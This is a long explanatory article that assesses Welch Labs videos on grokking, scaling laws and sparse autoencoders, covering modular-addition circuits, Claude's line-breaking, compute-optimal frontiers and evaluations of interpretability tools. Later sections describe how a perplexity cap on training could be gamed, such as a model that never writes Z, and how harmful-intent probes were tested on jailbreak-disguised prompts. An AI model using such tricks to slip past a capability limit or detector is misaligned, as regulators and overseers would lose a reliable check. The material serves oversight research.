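Knowing the final procedure also let the researchers look for it earlier in training. They measured "excluded loss", which is the network's error on its training examples after they remove the key frequencies from its output. Removing these frequencies should ruin the answers if the network is calculating them with waves, but should do little damage if it has memorised them, because memorised answers don't depend much on those few frequencies.

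Training then falls into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to about step 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fall. The network is learning its examples without the waves.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises. The network increasingly calculates answers that it had already memorised.
- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly drops, and the weights shrink sharply as the network loses what it memorised.

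So the jump in test accuracy comes after the network has built the general procedure. Until the jump, the memorised part still interferes with the network's answers to new sums. The change looks sudden only to someone who measures test accuracy alone.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero. The general procedure needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay favours it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). But weight decay isn't necessary in every setup. Power and colleagues turned it off for their million-step example, to emphasise how late generalisation can start, though they found that it greatly reduced the amount of data a network needed. They suggested that noise in training might also help. Their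 networks learned from random batches, which adds noise, while Nanda and colleagues used all the examples at every step.

Excluded loss is of limited use as a warning sign because researchers can calculate it only if they already know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could trace the hidden progress afterwards but had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

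### What Welch left out

Welch is unusually candid for the maker of a popular video, and lists two of the video's simplifications in the technical notes. The first breakdown of a wave pattern into components omits a fourth one, 0.26 × cos(2π × 4*i*/113) × cos(2π × 109*j*/113), where *i* and *j* are the two inputs, because Welch wanted to avoid explaining negative frequencies. The omission is harmless. For whole numbers, a frequency of 109 gives the same cosine values as a frequency of 4, so the missing component, as written, is another product of the kind the video explains. The second simplification is in the part on excluded loss, where the video doesn't show the removal of the 8π/113 frequency from the network's final output.

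A third note is about how the network multiplies cos(*wx*) by cos(*wy*), which it must do to produce cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)). Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that may depend on the other. The perceptron's ReLU units can also approximate a product by applying a nonlinear function to a sum. Welch found more evidence for attention than for the ReLU units "as suggested by Nanda et al."

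Welch did well to test this instead of repeating the paper, but the contrast is too sharp. In the published paper, Nanda and colleagues credit the attention and perceptron layers together, and report that two of the four attention heads already contain approximate products. They also don't explain exactly how the perceptron computes its part. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier work describes the perceptron's inputs and outputs but treats the ReLU step between them as a black box.

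### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seem to solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the procedure described above the clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal for both numbers, attention could no longer multiply, but the networks still learned to add, using a method the researchers named the pizza algorithm.

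An ordinary clock face shows how it works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the centre, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12. Every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This takes only addition and absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

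The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are different. On a circle with an odd number of positions, such as 59 or 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a pizza network's circles, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

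This weakness also makes the pizza algorithm detectable, because a pizza network's score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, while a clock network's shouldn't. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

Many networks used neither algorithm, and this is the result that fits the title least. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. Liu told Quanta Magazine that about 40% of the learned algorithms were versions of the clock or pizza and that the team couldn't decipher the rest. The results show that a network can learn to add perfectly in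 a way that experts can't decipher, though not that most standard networks do, because the experiments deliberately varied the strength of attention.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition. In one of the seven, by Zhong and colleagues, most of the networks weren't circular, so the circle is less universal than that suggests.

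### Whether the clock exists at all

In the same month as the video, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction between clocks and pizzas, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the numbers that reach the neurons just before the ReLU. In both, more than 99% of the variation for a given frequency fitted a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

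If they are right, the multiplication happens at the ReLU, which contradicts Welch's evidence that it happens in attention. But they studied addition modulo 59, while Welch reports strong product terms in a network trained modulo 113, so neither result settles what happens in the other network. In both accounts, the network starts with points on circles and finishes with waves that peak at the correct sum.

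Researchers now know how ReLU units can work without attention. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in a pizza network acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that adding up the neurons approximates the area under it. This area is ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *a* and *b* are the inputs and *k* is the frequency, so it is greatest for the correct answer *c*. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result. If each neuron receives a wave for one input plus a wave for the other, with random starting points and suitable output weights, the network's chance of giving the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

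*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network more broadly, as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. In the table for 50 + 80, for example, 17 and 25 both fit frequency 14 well, but 25 fits frequency 35 poorly.

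The basic explanation still holds, but researchers were still revising important details when Welch called this a model "we actually understand". Neither the video's chapter list nor the third-party notes mention the pizza algorithm or the undeciphered networks. If the video also omits them, viewers will probably think that networks always learn to add this way.

### Nanda's own assessment

Nanda and Lieberum published an earlier version of the work as a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). In a later review below the post, Nanda is very proud of the research but thinks people often overrate it. Nanda sees its main value as proof that researchers can reverse-engineer an unexpected algorithm from a trained network at all. Even so, Nanda says of the adding network that "this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

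Nanda also thinks that people draw the wrong lessons about large models. The techniques depended heavily on the mathematics of modular addition and aren't very useful elsewhere. Even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret, and people underestimate the difference. Nanda thinks there is little left to learn from this kind of work on small mathematical networks.

The same goes for grokking. Nanda calls it fragile because slightly more data makes a network generalise straight away, and slightly less leaves it memorising. It also takes a huge number of passes through the same examples. Google PAIR, a Google group that makes interactive explanations of machine learning, also warns that grokking disappears under different settings. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed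 a slightly unusual setup. Grokking is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot will suddenly understand a subject after long enough training.

### How Claude knows when to start a new line

The video's second example comes from a commercial language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a maximum width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line.

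In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, so Claude predicts a line break.

The researchers averaged Claude's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. Third-party notes on the Welch Labs video call this a "six-dimensional manifold", and the video's chapter title is "Anthropic finds 6D manifolds". That confuses the curve with the space around it. A manifold can have any number of dimensions, and this one has only one, the character count, just as a coiled wire is still a line even though it takes up three-dimensional space.

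The curve matters because attention compares vectors with dot products. If Claude stored the character count and the line width as plain numbers, their product at 42 characters would be 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100. The larger product would belong to the line with far more room left, so it wouldn't show how close a line is to its end. On a unit circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is greatest when the points line up. This is closely related to the trigonometry in the adding network. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but it allows a similar comparison.

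Claude carries out the task in stages:

1. Several attention heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens and their lengths. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.
2. Other heads rotate the curve for character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Their response is strongest when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Claude combines heads with different offsets.
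3. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

The researchers tested this by changing the activations. When they erased the six dimensions, Claude's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the activation for one count with the average activation for another, Claude changed where it broke the line.

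They also found that inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the prediction. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks positions, and some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to it. Inserting it drew their attention away from the line break. Of the 180 two-character sequences they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few most disruptive ones were mostly related to code. This is good evidence for the explanation because people would have had little reason to look for such a strange mistake without it.

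But the explanation covers one small skill. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. To explain how Claude chooses the next word, they relied on features from a dictionary of 10 million, without a similarly simple account. It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with openly available models, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles line breaks.

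### What "understand" would have to mean

Anyone could run the adding network on all 12,769 possible sums, but that only reproduces its answers. Yip and colleagues propose a stricter test of understanding, based on how much calculation someone needs to confirm an explanation, and running every input counts as no understanding. For their pizza network, they could set useful limits on the perceptron's approximation error from its weights, without running all the sums.

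At the other extreme, understanding could mean accounting for every weight. The adding network fails this test, as Nanda acknowledges in his review. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the network uses waves but still describes it as challenging to fully understand how transformers do modular addition, especially in theory.

A reasonable standard between these is that researchers understand a network if they can write down its procedure, replace its parts with that procedure and get the same answers. The adding network comes close enough to meeting this standard to justify Welch's word "understand". That judgment applies only to networks that researchers have examined, because another network that gives equally perfect answers might be one of those Liu's team couldn't decipher.

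"Most complex" is harder to defend. Nobody keeps a ranking, and the one-layer network isn't even the most complex in its own paper, since Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results with different numbers of layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the video's second example, is vastly more complex than any of them. It disproves the video's title if understanding a model only requires explaining one of its skills well, rather than understanding all of it.

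## What do the videos say about scaling laws, and has it held up?

OpenAI could roughly predict GPT-3's average error before training it, though nobody has written down the procedure inside the model the way researchers have for the adding network. The predictions came from scaling laws, the subject of Welch Labs' 24-minute video *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. In the video's description, Welch asks whether researchers have found "an ideal gas law for AI". The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following individual molecules, and a scaling law similarly relates a model's error to its size without describing individual weights.

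### What a wrong prediction costs

In these laws, error means cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model gave two of these tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.04.

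Halving the probability that the model gave the correct token always adds 0.69 to the loss. *why cant ai models cross this line* (2024), a blog post about the video, is therefore wrong to claim that the loss grows exponentially with confidence in incorrect answers. The loss does grow without limit, though. It is 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a 1% chance, and 9.2 if it gave it a 0.01% chance.

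3Blue1Brown's 2026 series approaches the same quantity through compression. Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950* recounts that Sanderson starts with the 1940s question of how far text can be compressed. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated this by having his wife, Betty, guess each next letter in a book. A good predictor can also compress text well, because it can assign short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones.

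For the second video, Sanderson asks what it costs to compress data when the probabilities are wrong. An invented language with only two tokens gives a concrete answer. Suppose each token is "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, regardless of what came before. The ideal code length for a token with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits:

| Model's probabilities for yes and no | Average loss | Bits for 1,000 tokens |
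|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% (correct) | 0.56 | 811 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 25% and 75% | 1.11 | 1,604 |

No model can get an average loss below 0.56, because the language is random. This minimum is the language's entropy. English has entropy too, because a phrase like "A neural network is a" has many reasonable continuations, so even a perfect model can't reach a loss of zero.

Third-party notes titled *Even scaled model cannot cross tthe compute efficent frontier* suggest that Welch also compares cross-entropy with a simpler measure called L1, the gap between 100% and the probability the model gives the correct token. L1 rewards overconfidence. In the two-token language, the accurate prediction of 75% for "yes" has an average gap of 0.375, but a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 100% has an average gap of only 0.25. With cross-entropy, the second model would get an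 infinite loss at the first "no".

Researchers often report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The 50–50 model has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice between two tokens.

### The formula and what a tenfold increase buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and computation. They also found, as slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise, that performance depends strongly on scale but only weakly on a model's shape, such as its depth or width. A follow-up paper from OpenAI reported similar laws for images and video.

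Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is irreducible because it stays the same however large *N* and *D* become. It is an estimate of the text's entropy, although it would also include any error that this kind of model can never eliminate. The other two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow.

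With an exponent of 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.2. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.04. Increasing the parameters to 70 billion cuts the size term from 0.18 to 0.08 and the total loss to 1.94. This removes more than half of the error due to size but lowers the total loss by only 5%. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.05.

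Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller exponent for model size, 0.076, which would cut the loss by 16% for each tenfold increase in size. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, because their formula for language had no irreducible term, so the 16% applies to the whole loss. Their law can't hold forever, since it would eventually put the loss below the entropy of language, and they said the trend had to level off at some point.

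### Conflicting advice about size and data

Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any budget increase on model size. According to 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, they expected data needs to grow only as computation to the power of 0.27. With ten times the computation, a company would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

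Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and training tokens equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of compute, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

They suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. This rate is usually lowered gradually by the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had taken some losses from partway through long runs, before the rate had finished falling, so these losses were higher than those from short runs that completed the reduction.

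This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed the discrepancy step by step. They found that it arose because Kaplan and colleagues hadn't counted the computation in the last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and hadn't tuned other training settings to each model's size. Matching the learning-rate reduction to the length of the run wasn't essential. Companies had therefore been given expensive advice based on a law that looked like physics but depended on how researchers counted computation and chose training settings.

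### Where the line comes from

GPT-3's training took about 3,640 petaflop-days, according to *why cant ai models cross this line*. A petaflop-day is a day of calculation at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this is 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same result for 175 billion parameters and GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. The same budget could have paid for very different models. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives these losses (on their text, not OpenAI's):

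| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7.5 trillion | 0.183 | 0.102 | 1.975 |
| 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.118 | 0.146 | 1.954 |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| 1 trillion | 52.5 billion | 0.034 | 0.409 | 2.133 |

The lowest loss for this budget is about 1.954. Repeating the calculation for every budget and joining the lowest points gives the line in Welch's title, which researchers call the compute-efficient (or compute-optimal) frontier. OpenAI first drew it from real training runs. Each model's loss falls and then flattens as training continues. Larger models flatten later and at a lower loss, so the frontier runs along the bottom of all the curves. It looks straight when both axes are logarithmic.

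No model crosses this line partly because the line is defined by the best results researchers have had with a particular training method. A better method would produce a lower line. Nobody has proved that a network can't do better with the same computation. The only proven limit is entropy, and any figure for the entropy of English is an estimate.

The title suggests otherwise, but Welch is more careful elsewhere. According to Maso Campus, the video asks whether the limit is a fundamental law or a result of current approaches. In the description, Welch even links to two papers that "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier". Both came out in 2022, two years before the video:

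- *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher and colleagues) showed that error can fall faster than a power law when researchers choose which training examples to keep. They demonstrated this in theory and in experiments with image networks.
- *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay and colleagues) continued the training of PaLM, a Google language model, for a short time with a different mix of prediction tasks. The result matched the fully trained PaLM with about half the computation.

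The first half of the title was already wrong when Welch published the video, and the evidence was in the video's description. A viewer who saw only the title would believe there was a barrier.

*Does the Efficiency Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?*, a conference abstract, takes the comparison with physics further by proposing a model of network dynamics that reproduces the frontier with an exponent of 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. But reproducing one fitted curve is weak evidence for a law of nature, especially since the curve shifts when the training data improves.

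Loss has also fallen unusually fast recently. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether the company crossed the old frontier. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation instead. If OpenAI simply used much more computation, the models could all lie on the old frontier.

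### Why would loss follow a power law?

The second half of Welch's title, "we don't know why", has held up better. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what a larger model does with its extra parameters.

One explanation of scaling laws starts with the shape of the data. Welch's references include *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, by Sharma and Kaplan, and the third-party notes suggest the video spends several minutes on the idea. An image of a handwritten digit may have hundreds of pixels, but realistic digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and thickness, so they lie on a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images.

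Suppose a network divides this manifold into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. More parameters allow more and smaller regions. With ten times as many regions, each is a tenth as wide on a one-dimensional curve, but less than 5% narrower on a 50-dimensional manifold, because the extra regions must be spread over 50 directions. If the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width, it falls as *N*^(−4/*d*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *d* is the number of dimensions. For *d* = 50, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 17%.

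The theory explains why progress is so slow and why the exponent differs between kinds of data. But it is hard to test on language, because the number of dimensions it requires depends on the fit. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies about 53 dimensions, while the 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues implies about 12.

3Blue1Brown suggests instead that superposition might partly explain why larger models do so well. Sanderson and Sun had a plausible argument for this in 2024 but no formula. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) supplied one.

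They modified the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The main experiment used 10,240 features, some much more common than others. The researchers controlled how much superposition a network used by changing the training rule. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. With a reversed version that pulled each feature's vector towards length one, it represented nearly all of them in overlapping directions.

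These two settings produced different scaling laws. With little superposition, the loss came from features the network had left out, and it followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did too. With strong superposition, the loss came from interference between features and was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of frequencies. When many vectors share a space, the average squared dot product between them is about 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions halves the interference.

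Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the size-dependent part of the loss to a power of the model's width (the length of its vectors). Their theory predicts an exponent of 1, and they measured 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla and its smaller relatives, parameter count grows roughly as width to the power of 2.52. Multiplying 2.52 by the refitted exponent for parameter count, 0.35, gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

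Those numbers are close to the prediction, and one theory accounts for both. The evidence from inside the models is less convincing. The researchers treated each token as a feature and found that the overlaps between token vectors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to width, but this is also true of random vectors. The overlaps can also be much larger than the geometry requires. Luisto's average cosine similarity of 0.27 for GPT-2 implies an average squared overlap of at least 0.07, more than 50 times the 1/768 expected for random vectors.

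The toy networks also have no attention or perceptron layers. Liu and colleagues accept that a real model loses accuracy in these layers as well as in storing features. They argue that the two losses should be about equal in a well-proportioned model, but they can't derive this. They also didn't study how loss depends on the amount of data, although the data term is the larger of the two removable terms in Chinchilla's loss. They expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters, so the theory may fit the largest models least well.

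If they are right, superposition helps larger models for a different reason than 3Blue1Brown gives. Sanderson and Sun emphasise that a slightly larger space can hold vastly more ideas. But even the small networks with strong superposition already represent nearly every feature, and a larger space mainly reduces the interference between features. That benefit grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially, which fits the slow gains that companies see.

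The two theories are compatible, because a model could be limited both by how finely it divides up the data and by how cleanly it stores features. In a third group of theories, networks learn separate skills in order of how common they are. This leads to the same mathematics as the toy networks with little superposition.

### What pretraining loss misses

Scaling laws apply to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This has produced reasoning models, which work through problems at length in writing before they answer.

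The change was under way when Welch released the video. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which only give the loss a company can expect for what it spends on pretraining, but it means the line in the video accounted for a shrinking share of the improvement in new models.

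Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, made this point in December 2026 in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

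For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives more of Anthropic's figures, in which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A minimum pretraining loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

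Comparing losses across companies is even harder because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If one model treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its average loss per token is 0.69, although its prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their losses look lower. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

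A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. They expect auditors to catch this trick but worry about subtler ones. They still think the proposal would help as one of several limits.

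### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't be enough to predict what a new model can do, partly because many tasks require a series of correct steps. If an answer has 20 tokens and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 82% of the time. The average loss per token falls by only about 0.1, but to a user the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

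Loss is also an average over all the text, most of which may have nothing to do with a given ability. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and depends on a clever step at one of them. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, the average loss falls by 0.004. That is less than a fifth of the yearly improvement OpenAI was making before 2026, but the change could determine whether the model finds the proof.

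Scaling laws can't be used to identify that token, because they describe the model by a single quantity measured from outside. Pachocki says modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from a "simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

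In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks companies may not be testing for them yet.

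## How much of a large language model can researchers explain now?

Researchers can sometimes work out why a large language model gave a particular answer, but they can't explain any model as a whole. Their tools have improved since Welch Labs released *The Dark Matter of AI* in December 2024. They also have more reason to doubt the sparse autoencoder, the tool in that video, because several groups have since compared it with simpler methods.

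### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Golden Gate Claude showed that a feature could change what a model writes, but not whether features do this better than an easier method, such as asking the model to mention a bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's machine-written labels for features.

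In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, even for an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction.

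In the detection test, each method had to pick out passages that contained the concept. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
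| LoRA | Train a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Word counts | Count the words in the passage | – | 0.914 |

The autoencoder features did badly at both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts better, although a language model had written the test passages, which probably made the concepts unusually easy to identify from vocabulary.

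Poor labels explain much of the detection result. When Wu and colleagues chose the best feature for each concept using example passages instead of published labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score stayed about the same, at 0.157. A feature can therefore detect a concept well and still be a poor way to make a model write about it.

Templeton and colleagues had mostly failed to steer Claude using a simple version of difference in means with a few examples. Wu and colleagues gave the method 72 examples with each concept and 72 without, and it outperformed the autoencoder.

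Comparing feature steering with prompting is somewhat unfair, because companies train models to follow prompts. Low steering scores weaken the claim that features offer unusually good control, but features can still be useful for research because prompting reveals nothing about what happens inside a model.

### A task chosen to suit autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a practical task on which autoencoders should have an advantage. They chose detecting whether a user intends harm, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources.

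The new prompts were disguised in ways that the detectors hadn't seen in training. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model break its rules. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capitals.

The simpler method used for comparison was a linear probe, which takes the dot product of an activation with a single direction fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They thought a detector that used only a few features would be less prone to this and would work better on new prompts.

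Instead, the probe did better on the new prompts, scoring 0.999 on the same scale as the detection test above. The best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 features fit them and was nearly perfect on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoder also lost some of the relevant information. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the originals. Most of the information was therefore still in the reconstructed activations, but no small set of features captured it well.

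The researchers couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had missed a concept of harmful intent that Gemma uses or whether Gemma has no simple concept of it. The second explanation would reflect less badly on the autoencoders, but they would still be a poor choice for detecting harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. The final probes benefited from this discovery because the team corrected the data before training them. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also expose accidental patterns like this.

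Smith and colleagues mentioned a study of biology-related misuse, led by Bricken, that found a slight advantage for autoencoders. They also accepted that one failure might only mean they had chosen the wrong task. But they worried that researchers had rarely found a task where autoencoders clearly won. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in the method, and they moved on to other work.

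### Better labels and fragile steering

A year after AxBench, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and openly available autoencoders. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the effect of steering was sensitive to layer, strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

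In one study, researchers called a feature interpretable only if it was reliably active when the concept appeared in the input and changing it changed the concept's role in the output. Impressive demonstrations often meet this standard for one prompt, but it takes many prompts to show that a feature is reliable. Because the researchers had no access to the inside of Claude, they assumed that different models learn similar features, so their results are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's features.

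In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the labels were making autoencoders perform worse. They replaced the machine-written labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature of Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that matched best. They kept the 50 best matches and repeated AxBench's steering test.

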